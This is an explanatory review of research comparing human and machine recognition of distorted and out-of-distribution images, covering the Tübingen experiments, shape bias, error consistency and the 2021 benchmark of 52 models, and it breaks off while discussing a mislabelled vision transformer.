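# Has large-scale pretraining closed the gap between people and machines in recognising out-of-distribution images?

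## The gap before 2021 and how it is measured

Object recognition means naming what a picture shows. People can do this at a glance with nearly any kind of picture, including photographs, pencil drawings and blurred frames from a security camera. Computer programs learned to do it well during the 2010s, but at first only with clear photographs. Since about 2017, researchers have measured how far programs fall behind people on unusual pictures. Since 2021, they have also asked whether programs trained on very large image collections still fall behind.

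Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot show whether the gap on out-of-distribution images has closed. The usual test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) already cited a neural network with an error rate of 3.57% on ImageNet, against 5.1% for people. An error means that the right label is not among five guesses. The form of the test contributes a good deal to the human error rate. Few people can tell a hundred breeds of dog apart, and those who took the test needed about a minute per image.

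The network's figure has a different weakness. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so any regularity the two share will raise the score, even if it has little to do with the object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a network that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to contain the outline of a car or a cat. Its five best guesses still included the right label for 70% of the ImageNet test photographs.

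An out-of-distribution (OOD) image lacks such regularities. It differs systematically from a model's training images, but the correct label stays the same. For example, a photo of a dog with heavy noise added should still be labelled "dog".

A convolutional network (CNN) is an image model that runs the same small filters across the whole picture. Because each filter covers only a small area, the network can lose the picture's wider context, as Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* A vision transformer (ViT) instead divides the picture into patches and passes information between all of them.

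Pretraining is a first, broad round of training on a large dataset. Engineers then use the model directly or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset that is more specific to a task. A web-scale dataset holds hundreds of millions to billions of images from the internet, with little filtering. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a model (and a training method) that learns to match images with their captions. The early comparisons with people included no models trained at this scale and mostly tested CNNs trained on ImageNet alone.

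### One test for people and networks

Much of the evidence comes from one laboratory at the University of Tübingen and one experimental procedure. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure, which later studies kept with small changes. The participant sits in front of a calibrated screen in a dark room. A small square marks the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds. The image then appears for 200 milliseconds, immediately followed by a patch of random noise for another 200. The screen then shows sixteen icons for 1.5 seconds, and the participant has to click on one: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. There is no "don't know" button, and a missed click counts as a wrong answer. Random guessing would get 6.25% of the images right.

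The noise patch, or mask, makes the comparison with networks fairer. A standard CNN passes an image through its layers once, in one direction, whereas the brain has feedback connections throughout and can keep processing an image after it disappears. A short exposure followed by a mask suppresses that extra processing as far as a behavioural experiment can. "Human accuracy" in this literature therefore means accuracy after a glance, and a model that exceeds it has outperformed people who saw each image only briefly. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) concede in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that people might score higher with more time.

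The laboratory also tests few people, usually between four and ten per image set, and shows each of them often more than a thousand images. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this is better than crowdsourcing, where an experimenter cannot control the screen, the viewing distance or the participant's attention. The drawback is a narrow sample. The participants in the 2017 experiments were all students at one university, and one was an author of the paper.

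Networks need a translation step before they can take the same test. A CNN trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 scores, which one can read as probabilities, and none of them is for "dog". The researchers therefore use WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, to find which ImageNet classes belong under each of the sixteen categories. A German shepherd is a kind of dog, so its score counts towards "dog". In all, 227 of the 1,000 classes find a place this way, and the rest drop out. The score for a category is then the average over its classes:

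category score = (sum of the scores of its K classes) / K

The category with the highest average is the network's answer.

Scores are averaged rather than summed because the categories contain very different numbers of ImageNet classes. Suppose a blurred picture scores 0.004 on each of a hundred dog breeds and 0.15 on each of two kinds of bicycle (these numbers are invented). The dog scores add up to 0.40 and the bicycle scores to 0.30, so a sum gives "dog", while the averages of 0.004 and 0.15 give "bicycle". ImageNet has roughly the same number of images in each class, so dogs, with over a hundred classes, make up more than a tenth of the training set, and training biases a network towards them. Averaging is justified because all sixteen categories appear equally often in the test, and dividing by the number of classes removes this bias.

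Geirhos and colleagues decided against retraining the network's last layer on sixteen categories, because every retraining involves choices that could bias the result. The group's 2018 paper on distortions describes a sum, while its 2020 and 2021 papers use the average, so the early network scores may not be strictly comparable with the later ones.

### What the early tests found

Dodge and Karam compared three CNNs with 15 people recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The task was to tell ten breeds of dog apart, and the participants could consult example photographs of each breed at any time. Every test photograph first appeared at its strongest level of blur or noise. If a participant named the breed correctly, the experimenters assumed success at the milder levels too; if not, they showed a milder version later. This order kept people from recognising a degraded picture because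 they had already seen it clean. The CNNs went through the same sequence.

Dodge and Karam found that people and networks did about equally well on clean photographs, with people scoring 92.9% after one participant who had scored 8% was excluded. People did much better on blurred and noisy photographs, and they stayed ahead even after the networks were fine-tuned on blurred or noisy images. Blur hurt people more than noise did, while noise hurt the networks more, which hints that the two relied on different features of the image. The study used only 200 test photographs, set no time limit, and tested fine distinctions among dogs more than everyday recognition.

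The Tübingen experiments measured the effect of noise more precisely. Geirhos and colleagues shifted the brightness of each pixel in greyscale, low-contrast photographs by a random amount. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a noise width of 0.1 means a shift of up to 0.1 in either direction.

| Observer | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People (five) | 80.5% | 75.1% |
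| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

As noise is added, VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, goes from nine points ahead of people to 31 points behind them. People lose about five points and VGG-16 loses about 46. With stronger noise, the networks' answers also become less varied. AlexNet and GoogLeNet end up answering "bottle" for almost every image, whereas people who can barely see the object still spread their guesses across the sixteen categories.

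*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended this comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 trials, and replaced two of the networks with stronger ones. The size of the gap depended heavily on the distortion. People and networks differed little when a picture was turned grey or its colours were swapped for their opposites. People had a small advantage with low contrast and with two manipulations of the picture's spatial frequencies (the fine and coarse patterns that make it up). Their advantage was larger with random noise, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), rotation, and three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which scrambles a picture locally or globally.

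To test whether networks lacked only the lifetime of exposure that people have had to fog, rain and bad light, the researchers trained CNNs from scratch on distorted images. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people by a wide margin on that distortion, so the architecture was evidently able to cope, but the skill did not carry over to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on images with uniform noise, the kind in the table above, although the two look much alike to a person. Training on many distortions at once did not help with a new one either. Networks that had seen every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise got 11% to 14% right on the missing kind, while a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

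Dodge and Karam's networks did worse than people even on the distortions used for fine-tuning, so the two studies seem to disagree about what training can do. The most likely explanation is the amount of data, since Dodge and Karam had 250 training photographs while the Tübingen networks trained on about a fifth of ImageNet. In either case, nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, and once a network has trained on the test distortion, the test image is no longer OOD. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people coped with many of these exact manipulations without having seen them before the experiment.

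### Texture against shape

The distortion experiments show that CNNs fail but do little to explain why. In the 2019 texture study, Geirhos and colleagues proposed that people recognise objects mainly by shape, while CNNs trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. This would explain why CNNs did worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove its texture. That evidence is ambiguous, however, because a black silhouette on white also looks nothing like a photograph, and a network might fail because the image is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks texture.

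The researchers therefore built cue-conflict images, which have the outline of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An algorithm called style transfer made 1,280 of them from object and texture pictures that four CNNs had all classified correctly beforehand. The instructions told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. One can then count, among all answers that name either the shape or the texture, how many name the shape. This share is the shape bias:

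shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People followed shape rather than texture in 95.9% of these decisions, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A typical CNN of the time would therefore usually classify the cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

The formula leaves out every answer that names neither object, and the study notes that many of the images were hard for people and networks alike. If a model gives 40 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 40 answers that fit neither, its shape bias is 67%, although it has named the shape on only 40 images in a hundred. Shape bias describes a preference, and a model can have a strong preference and poor eyesight. (The published accounts also differ on a detail of the procedure. The texture study gives a viewing time of 300 milliseconds, while a later paper that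 reuses its data gives 200.)

The preference depended on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, and it did better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on almost all distortions it had never seen, with blur the exception. However, its first-guess accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs fell from 76% to 60%. Training on repainted and normal images together, then fine-tuning on the normal ones, removed this loss. The same architecture could therefore learn to rely on either shape or texture, which counts against the idea that convolution by itself forces a network to rely on texture. The improvement on unseen distortions is also hard to reconcile with the noise experiments of the same year, in which training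 on some distortions gave almost no improvement on others. Perhaps repainting forces a network to change which features it relies on, while noise can be learned as one more special case.

### Measures of the gap

Three measures from the 2021 benchmark describe how close a model comes to people. The simplest is accuracy difference. For every image set, every condition within it (a particular noise level, say) and every person, it takes the difference between the person's accuracy and the model's, squares it, and averages:

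accuracy difference = average of (person's accuracy − model's accuracy)²

Accuracy difference squares the gap between a model's accuracy and people's in each condition, so a surplus in one condition cannot cancel a deficit in another. A score of zero means the two match exactly. Squaring also hides the direction of the gap, so a model that beats people by ten percentage points gets the same 0.01 as one that trails them by ten. Because the score measures how close a model is to human accuracy and not how accurate it is, it has to be read alongside plain accuracy.

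Two observers with the same accuracy may still fail on entirely different images. Observed consistency is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong:

observed consistency = (images both right + images both wrong) / all images

The problem with this number is that accurate observers often agree by chance. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time. They agree on at least 90% of the images even if they never fail on the same one.

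Error consistency corrects for this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, took it over from the social sciences, where it goes by the name of Cohen's kappa and measures how far two raters agree. The first step is to work out how often two observers would agree if their errors had nothing to do with each other. With accuracies p and q, that is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong:

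expected agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most there could be:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If one observer is 90% accurate and another is 80% accurate, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74% of the images. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23, which indicates only a modest link between their errors.

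A kappa of 1 means that two observers succeed and fail on exactly the same images, 0 means that they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they share fewer errors than chance predicts. Kappa cannot reach 1 if the observers differ in accuracy. In the example, one observer makes twice as many errors as the other, so kappa is highest when all the errors of the better observer fall among those of the weaker one. They would then agree on 90% of the images, and kappa would be 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. A low kappa between a person and a weak model can therefore reflect the model's low accuracy as well as a different way of seeing.

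The measure also requires everyone to classify the same images. In the 2018 distortion experiments, different participants saw different selections, so the laboratory had to test people again on those distortions for the 2021 benchmark.

Geirhos and colleagues applied kappa to sixteen CNNs and to the participants of the texture study. On cue-conflict images and line drawings, the kappa between CNNs and people was close to zero. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, though far from perfectly, so a sensible target for a model is the kappa between two people, not 1. The CNNs agreed with each other even more closely than people did, despite their different designs. CORnet-S, a network with feedback loops, was then a leading model of the brain's visual system, but its errors were much like those of a plain ResNet-50. Dodge and Karam had also found almost no correlation between the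 errors of people and networks, using a coarser method that compared which breeds each confused with one another.

A high kappa does not prove that two observers work in the same way, just as two sorting programs can follow different steps and always return the same list. Kappa also does not distinguish between different wrong answers, although, as Tuli and colleagues note, calling a car a truck seems a more human mistake than calling it a dog. Kappa can still provide strong evidence against a shared strategy, because observers whose errors overlap no more than chance predicts are very unlikely to share one.

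### Three meanings of a closed gap

These measures matter because "the gap is closed" can refer to average accuracy, accuracy on every kind of shift, or errors.

Equal average accuracy is the weakest of these claims and the easiest to establish. It requires only that a model and a group of people get the same share of images right across a collection of tests, so the result depends on which tests are included. For example, if people score 80% on both noisy pictures and silhouettes, and a model scores 95% on noisy pictures and 65% on silhouettes, their averages are equal. Adding a second noise test would put the model ahead, while adding a second silhouette test would put it behind.

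Equal accuracy on every kind of shift would rule out that sort of trade. It asks the model to keep up with people on noise and on silhouettes separately, and on whatever else anyone thinks of testing. No finite benchmark can fully establish this, since there is always another distortion, and the failure of noise training to carry over from one kind of noise to the next shows that the worry is a practical one. A single reliable counterexample, on the other hand, is enough to refute it. (Work on naturally varying photographs adds effective robustness, a measure of how far accuracy on a shifted test exceeds what a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts.)

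Making the same errors as people is an even stricter requirement. A model could match people's accuracy on every distortion at every strength and still fail on images that people recognise easily, while recognising others that people can't. This matters a great deal to a scientist who wants a model of human vision. It may not matter much to an engineer who wants as few mistakes as possible, and errors that differ from people's can even be useful where a person checks the machine's work. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the image sets they tested but still made different errors.

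## 2021: fifty-two models tested against ninety people

For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on the same 17 sets of OOD images. Some of the models had trained on up to 940 million images, and two models scored higher than people on average. These averages leave out a lot of detail, and interpreting them correctly requires some knowledge of how the team built the test.

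### Images and participants

Five of the image sets each apply a single manipulation: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and "stylized" photographs, in which the style of a painting replaces the original texture. Five to ten people took each set. The cue-conflict set has 1,280 images, but the silhouette and edge-drawing sets have only 160 each, or ten per category.

The other twelve sets distort photographs. Three distortions are either on or off: removing the colour, swapping colours for their opposites, and equalising the power spectrum, which gives every picture the same balance of coarse and fine patterns. Rotation turns the picture by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The remaining eight are uniform noise, low contrast, low-pass filtering (blur), high-pass filtering, phase noise (which shifts the coarse and fine patterns against each other) and three versions of the eidolon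 distortion. These eight come in seven or eight levels, from untouched to unrecognisable. Four people took each set and saw 1,120 or 1,280 images apiece.

The 17 sets total 85,120 trials. The 90 participants are also a sum over the sets, so anyone who took part in two would count twice. Thirty of the 90 come from the edge, silhouette and cue-conflict experiments of the earlier texture study, whose data the team reused.

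For the new experiments, each participant first took an eye test and practised on 320 undistorted photographs. During practice, the screen highlighted the right category and a beep marked every mistake. In the experiment, participants saw only their overall score after each block of 80 images, so they could not learn from individual errors on distorted pictures. They earned €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15 for good performance. The team cropped the distorted photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the networks receive, whereas in 2018 people had often seen slightly larger versions.

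### Levels left out of the scores

The scores leave out 32 of the 73 levels in the twelve graded sets. The team excluded the easiest level of each set because it does not test OOD recognition. A photograph at full contrast, for example, is an ordinary photograph. The team also excluded every level at which people averaged below 20%, because comparing a model's errors with those of people who are guessing is pointless. This removed another 20 levels, including four of the eight levels in the third eidolon set, the two strongest noise levels, and the 3% and 1% contrast levels.

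A cutoff of 20% is fairly strict, since guessing gets 6.25% right. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the human data and found that people scored significantly above chance in 54 of 65 distorted conditions. They may have recognised nothing in the other eleven, but the cutoff removed 20 levels, so people could probably still make out some objects at nearly half of those.

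Some cutoff does seem necessary. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024), which pooled comparisons from all the image sets, found that people resembled each other less than models did, and suggested that guessing on unrecognisable images might be a reason. The rule is based only on human performance, so it discards levels where people fail, even if a model still does well, but keeps levels where models fail and people don't. Any resulting bias in the averages would favour people, which makes a model's lead slightly more convincing.

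The 17 sets then count equally in the average, so greyscale, with one scored level, counts as much as uniform noise, with five. Three of the sets are eidolons and two are colour changes, so a different choice of distortions could have given a different average.

### The models

Forty of the 52 models were trained only on the standard ImageNet set: 24 ordinary CNNs, eight self-supervised ones (which learn from images without labels), three vision transformers, and five adversarially trained CNNs (whose training images have small alterations chosen to mislead the network). Eight more were trained on the larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million images: six CNNs from a project called Big Transfer (BiT-M) and two vision transformers.

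That leaves only four models trained on hundreds of millions of images, so the 2021 evidence on web-scale pretraining comes from these four. CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions. Noisy Student, a large CNN, learned from 300 million images labelled by another network. Two CNNs called SWSL (semi-weakly supervised learning) used 940 million. The four models differ in architecture and training method as well as in data.

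### Accuracy

The table gives the main scores for some of the models. OOD accuracy and error consistency are averages over the 17 sets, and a lower accuracy difference means a closer match to people.

| Observer | Training images | OOD accuracy | Accuracy difference | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.040 | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 0.733 | 0.035 | 0.206 |
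| People | – | about 0.71 to 0.73 | lower than any model | higher than any model |
| CLIP | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.023 | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 0.706 | 0.033 | 0.222 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 0.698 | 0.028 | 0.237 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x1 | 14 million | 0.672 | 0.034 | 0.252 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 0.434 | 0.118 | 0.165 |

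The paper plots the human average as a bar but doesn't give the number. The bar falls between those for CLIP (70.8%) and the ViT-L trained on more data (73.3%), so people must have scored between the two. With four to ten people tested per image set, ViT-L's lead of at most 2.5 points is better described as a tie. Noisy Student leads people by about ten points or more, and Geirhos and colleagues ask whether this is the start of a new gap, this time in favour of machines.

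No other model passed people on average. The 24 ordinary CNNs score between 0.40 and 0.62, so the best of them was still about ten points behind, and most self-supervised models fell in the same range. The size of the training set does not decide the order on its own either, since SWSL used 940 million images and still came in below a transformer trained on 14 million. (Across all 52 models, though, a regression in the study did link larger datasets to higher accuracy.)

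The square root of accuracy difference is roughly the typical gap between a model and a person in a single condition. This gap is about 15 percentage points for CLIP, 20 for Noisy Student and 29 for ResNet-50. Part of it comes from variation among people. Still, despite this gap, CLIP's overall accuracy is within two and a half points of the human average, so it must be well ahead of people in some conditions and well behind in others. Noisy Student is more accurate than CLIP but has a larger gap, because beating people raises accuracy difference as much as trailing them does.

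CLIP's score also depends on the texts it is given. CLIP can classify images without training on labelled examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing each picture with short texts that contain the class names, such as "a bad photo of a dog". *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that in a later run on the same benchmark, CLIP scored 0.71 with 80 different phrasings per class and only 0.55 with one, which is level with ResNet-50. The images and the model's image-processing layers are the same in both cases, so a good part of CLIP's near-human accuracy comes from a careful choice of text.

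### Twelve sets for the models, five for people

The best models beat people on twelve image sets, while people kept their lead on five. The study's design also happens to divide the sets into twelve graded distortions and five single manipulations, but the two groupings don't match. For example, people stayed ahead on blur, a graded distortion, while models overtook them on stylized photographs, a single manipulation.

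The twelve wins are not equally impressive, because on some of these sets the gap was already small. The table compares the 2021 result with the gap the same laboratory found in 2018 for CNNs trained on ImageNet.

| Image sets | Human lead in 2018 | More accurate in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, false colour | Little or none | Best models |
| Low contrast, phase noise, power equalisation | Small | Best models |
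| Uniform noise, high-pass, rotation, eidolon I, II and III | Larger | Best models |
| Stylized photographs | Not in that study | Best models |
| Low-pass (blur) | Larger | People |
| Sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflict | Not in that study | People |

The results on uniform noise, high-pass filtering, rotation and the three eidolon sets matter most. People had a clear advantage on these six sets three years earlier, but the best models had now closed the gap. This is strong evidence that the old gap on distorted photographs was not permanent. Noise is the most striking case, because a few years earlier CNNs trained on one kind of noise had failed on another.

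A model's win on low-contrast images may also partly reflect the limits of human eyesight. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, however faint the picture is, but people have to see the picture on a screen and may fail to make out an object they know well.

On all five sets where people stayed ahead, the object's texture is missing, blurred or misleading. People therefore kept their lead mostly where recognition depends on shape, which fits the earlier finding that CNNs rely on texture. Stylized photographs fit this explanation less well, because their texture is also misleading but people did not stay ahead on them. Perhaps repainting a photograph leaves more detail inside the object than an outline or silhouette does.

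None of the 52 models matched people's preference for shape on cue-conflict images. Jaini and colleagues report a shape bias of 92% to 99% for individual people. ResNet-50 reaches 21%, a ViT-L trained on the larger ImageNet 42%, and CLIP 57% with its 80 phrasings. With a single phrasing, CLIP's shape bias is 80% but its accuracy is much lower, so its shape bias depends partly on how the text is phrased.

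Cue-conflict images differ from the rest of the group because the human lead on them depends on a convention. Computing accuracy requires deciding whether a cat with elephant skin is a cat or an elephant, and people can only come out ahead if the answer is "cat". A model that answers "elephant" weights the cues differently from people, which may or may not count as a failure to recognise the picture. Without this set, the human lead rests on four kinds of image.

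An average over a whole set of images can also hide how the lead changes with the level of distortion. Xu and colleagues tested a range of newer and older models on the same images and report that models typically do better than people at the mildest levels of distortion, while people often do better on severely blurred images. So although people do better on the blurred images overall, they can do worse on those that are only slightly blurred.

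### Errors on the same images

The models rank differently on error consistency than on accuracy. CLIP comes first with a kappa of 0.281, against 0.208 for ResNet-50. Noisy Student, the most accurate model by far, scores 0.169, about the same as AlexNet. The study's overall ranking for humanlike behaviour averages each model's ranks on accuracy difference, observed consistency and error consistency. CLIP is first in that ranking too, and Noisy Student is eighteenth.

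Noisy Student has the highest observed consistency of all the models, 0.764. This measure does not correct for chance, and most of the agreement would be expected from two observers who are usually right.

People agree with one another more than any model agrees with them. The paper again draws the human-to-human value as a bar without printing the number, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference between humans and machines in this data as roughly 0.2. Adding that to the scores of ResNet-50 and CLIP would place the human-to-human kappa somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. CLIP has thus covered part of the distance from an ordinary CNN to a second human observer, probably less than half.

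The 2021 study reported its kappa values without any measure of uncertainty. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the recorded trials many thousands of times and recomputing the scores each time. The gap between people and models remained, but many differences between models were uncertain because each model's 95% interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. CLIP's lead of 0.03 over the best BiT-M network and the exact order in the middle of the table may therefore not reflect real differences.

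The results on sketches are the most encouraging. Most of the 52 models, whether CNNs or transformers and whether or not they were trained with labels, fail on the same images and so form one block, while people form another. CLIP and SWSL are on the border between the two. They were the first models Geirhos and colleagues had found whose errors agreed more with people's than with those of standard models.

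The researchers suggest that such different models fail alike because they pick up the same shortcuts from similar training images. These shortcuts are regularities that predict the label in the training set but have little to do with the object. If so, changing the data should alter a model's errors more than changing its architecture. They compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different CNN trained on the same images, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on the repainted version of ImageNet. For edge drawings, kappa was 0.68 between the models with different architectures and 0.10 between those with different training sets. For stylized photographs, it was 0.56 and 0.09. For silhouettes, it was 0.71 and 0.67, which hardly fits the prediction.

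The hypothesis also implies that a model flexible enough to learn the usual shortcuts will share ResNet-50's errors, while a constrained one will not. The results mostly fit this prediction. A small vision transformer agreed with ResNet-50 more than the network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels did, though the difference was large for silhouettes (0.68 against 0.14) and negligible for cue-conflict images (0.48 against 0.44). Geirhos and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a starting point and leave open why the training set matters so much.

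### Why accuracy brought humanlike errors on only five sets

On the five sets where people lead, a model's accuracy predicts its error consistency almost perfectly, so models that recognise more sketches or silhouettes make errors more like people's. On the other twelve, more accurate models are no more humanlike in their errors. Geirhos and colleagues labelled the first group "promising" and the second "disappointing".

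Much of the contrast comes from whether people or the model are more accurate. In an invented example, people recognise 80 of 100 sketches and a weak model recognises 50, including 45 of the 80 that people recognise. Model and people agree on 60 sketches, compared with 50 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.20. Suppose the model improves and recognises 70. If people also recognise all 20 of the new successes, kappa rises to 0.47. If the new successes are spread evenly over the sketches the model used to miss, some are sketches that people get wrong, and kappa drops slightly, to 0.16.

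A model whose accuracy approaches that of people can therefore become more like them, but closer accuracy does not guarantee that it will. Kappa rose along with accuracy on the five sets, which is evidence that the better models came to recognise largely the same drawings and silhouettes as people do.

Once a model has overtaken people, further gains in its accuracy lower the highest kappa it can reach with them. Suppose that at some level of noise people get 40% right and a model gets 90% (again invented). The two must disagree on at least half of the images. The expected agreement is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, so kappa can't be higher than (0.50 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.14, even if the model recognises every image that people recognise. Klein and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, an observer who makes no errors has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone who makes some.

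This is a practical problem for the benchmark. Klein and colleagues found that in many of its conditions, models and people differ so much in accuracy that kappa could only be small. Two people tend to be closer in accuracy, so kappa between them can be higher. A highly accurate model may therefore look unlike people just because it makes fewer mistakes. To avoid this, Klein and colleagues recommend using images that people get right about half the time, because kappa then measures how closely the model's answers follow people's, whatever the model's accuracy.

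Noisy Student's kappa of 0.169 is therefore weaker evidence that it sees very differently from people than it first appears. Judging by average accuracy alone, its kappa with people could have been as high as almost 0.7. But the averages combine easy and hard conditions, and in some of the hard ones the highest possible kappa must be far lower.

The mismatch in accuracy is unlikely to explain everything. CLIP and the larger-data ViT-L are both within two and a half points of people on average, yet their kappas are 0.281 and 0.206. The comparison is imperfect because ViT-L strays further from human accuracy in individual conditions. The adversarially trained networks also support this conclusion. As this training became stronger, OOD accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.501, while error consistency rose from 0.178 to 0.240 and shape bias also increased. Something other than accuracy evidently makes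 errors humanlike, even if accuracy limits how well kappa can detect it.

### What 200 milliseconds allow

Geirhos and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 2021 paper that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance" on most of the image sets. "Feedforward" limits the claim to how well people do when they see an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The researchers chose this limit to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass. They add that people recognise everyday objects within 200 milliseconds, during a single fixation of the eye, and that studying what happens with more time would go beyond this core ability.

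The choice makes sense for a scientist asking whether a feedforward network is a good model of early vision. It is less suitable for the broader question of whether machines now recognise unusual images as well as people do, because a person trying to identify something in a blurred or noisy picture will normally keep looking at it and, as the paper concedes, may do better as a result.

The effect of longer viewing depends on the image set. People got fewer than three quarters of the images right, so they had plenty of room to improve. ViT-L's small lead would disappear if the human average rose by even three points. To erase Noisy Student's lead, it would have to rise by about ten to twelve points, which is harder to assume. At the strongest levels of noise or scrambling, longer viewing may not help at all, because some of the missing information may be unrecoverable. The 2021 experiment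 cannot settle this because it used only one exposure time. Later researchers varied the viewing time directly, though mostly with other kinds of image, such as objects in odd poses.

People saw each image for only a fifth of a second, so with a longer look they might catch up on the twelve sets where models lead. They were already ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blur, and more time is unlikely to make them worse. The human lead on those five sets, at least over the models of 2021, is therefore more secure than the models' lead on the other twelve.

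The team released the images, human answers and code as a toolbox called *modelvshuman*, so anyone can test a new model against the same 90 people. This made the benchmark a standard reference for later work, and it also means that newer models are still compared with answers people gave after a brief glance at each image in the original study.

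## 2021 to 2022: data, architecture or training objective

The models that caught up with people in 2021 differed from an ordinary ResNet-50 in several ways. CLIP, for example, learned from about 300 times as many images, used a transformer instead of a CNN, and learned to match pictures with captions instead of predicting labels. Any of these changes could have produced the gain, but the evidence favours the training images. "More data" can mean more pictures of a familiar kind or pictures of new kinds, and the effects of the two could not be separated in the 2021 comparison. In 2022, researchers began to separate them by training models under controlled conditions.

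### Two regressions over 52 models

Geirhos and colleagues fitted two linear regressions to the scores of their 52 models, one for OOD accuracy and one for error consistency with people. They sorted the models by architecture (CNN or transformer), objective (supervised or self-supervised) and dataset, where "small" meant standard ImageNet and "large" meant anything bigger. Models trained on 14 million and 940 million images were therefore both classed as "large".

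In the regression for accuracy, models with large datasets did better than models with small ones, and chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 4.65 × 10⁻⁹, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if dataset size had no effect). Transformers had no main effect (p = 0.86). Dataset size and architecture did interact (p = 0.017), which means that CNNs and transformers benefited to different degrees from a larger dataset. Averaging the published scores within each group shows the pattern:

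| Architecture | Mean OOD accuracy, standard ImageNet | Mean OOD accuracy, larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 0.540 (37 models) | 0.697 (9 models) |
| Transformers | 0.648 (3 models) | 0.703 (3 models) |

CNNs trained on more data score almost 16 points higher than CNNs trained on less, while the difference for transformers is under six points. Among models trained on large datasets, the two architectures score almost the same.

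In the regression for error consistency, large datasets again had a main effect (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁵), but this time so did transformers (p = 0.019), whose errors were more like people's. The training objective had no main effect (p = 0.10), though it interacted with dataset size (p = 0.006). The paper's main text mentions the effect of transformers in a passage about accuracy, but the appendix of full results lists it only under error consistency.

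The interaction with the training objective probably depends on very few models. All eight purely self-supervised networks used standard ImageNet, so at least one of the large-data models must also have been classed as self-supervised. CLIP is the obvious candidate. It has the highest error consistency of all 52 models, so the result may reflect something particular to CLIP.

The regressions account for 58% of the variation in accuracy and 50% of the variation in error consistency. They use models that various laboratories trained for their own purposes. A laboratory that collects hundreds of millions of images usually also trains a bigger network with a newer recipe, and a regression with three yes-or-no variables cannot control for those differences.

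### A transformer with the wrong label

The 2021 scores seem to allow a direct comparison of architectures. ResNet-50 scored 0.559, a ViT-L labelled as trained on standard ImageNet scored 0.706, and a ViT-L trained on 14 million images scored 0.733. At face value, changing the architecture adds about 15 points and the extra data adds less than three. Geirhos and colleagues interpreted the results similarly, describing the effects of architecture and data as additive.

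However, the label on the first ViT-L is probably wrong. The researchers took the weights of their three "ImageNet-trained" transformers from pytorch-image-models, a public library of image models. The library's change log, *Recent Changes* (2021), lists its first base-sized transformer on 21 October 2020, with 79.35% accuracy on ImageNet. Nine days later, the library had weights converted from Google's release, with 81.8% for the base model and 83.1% for the large one.

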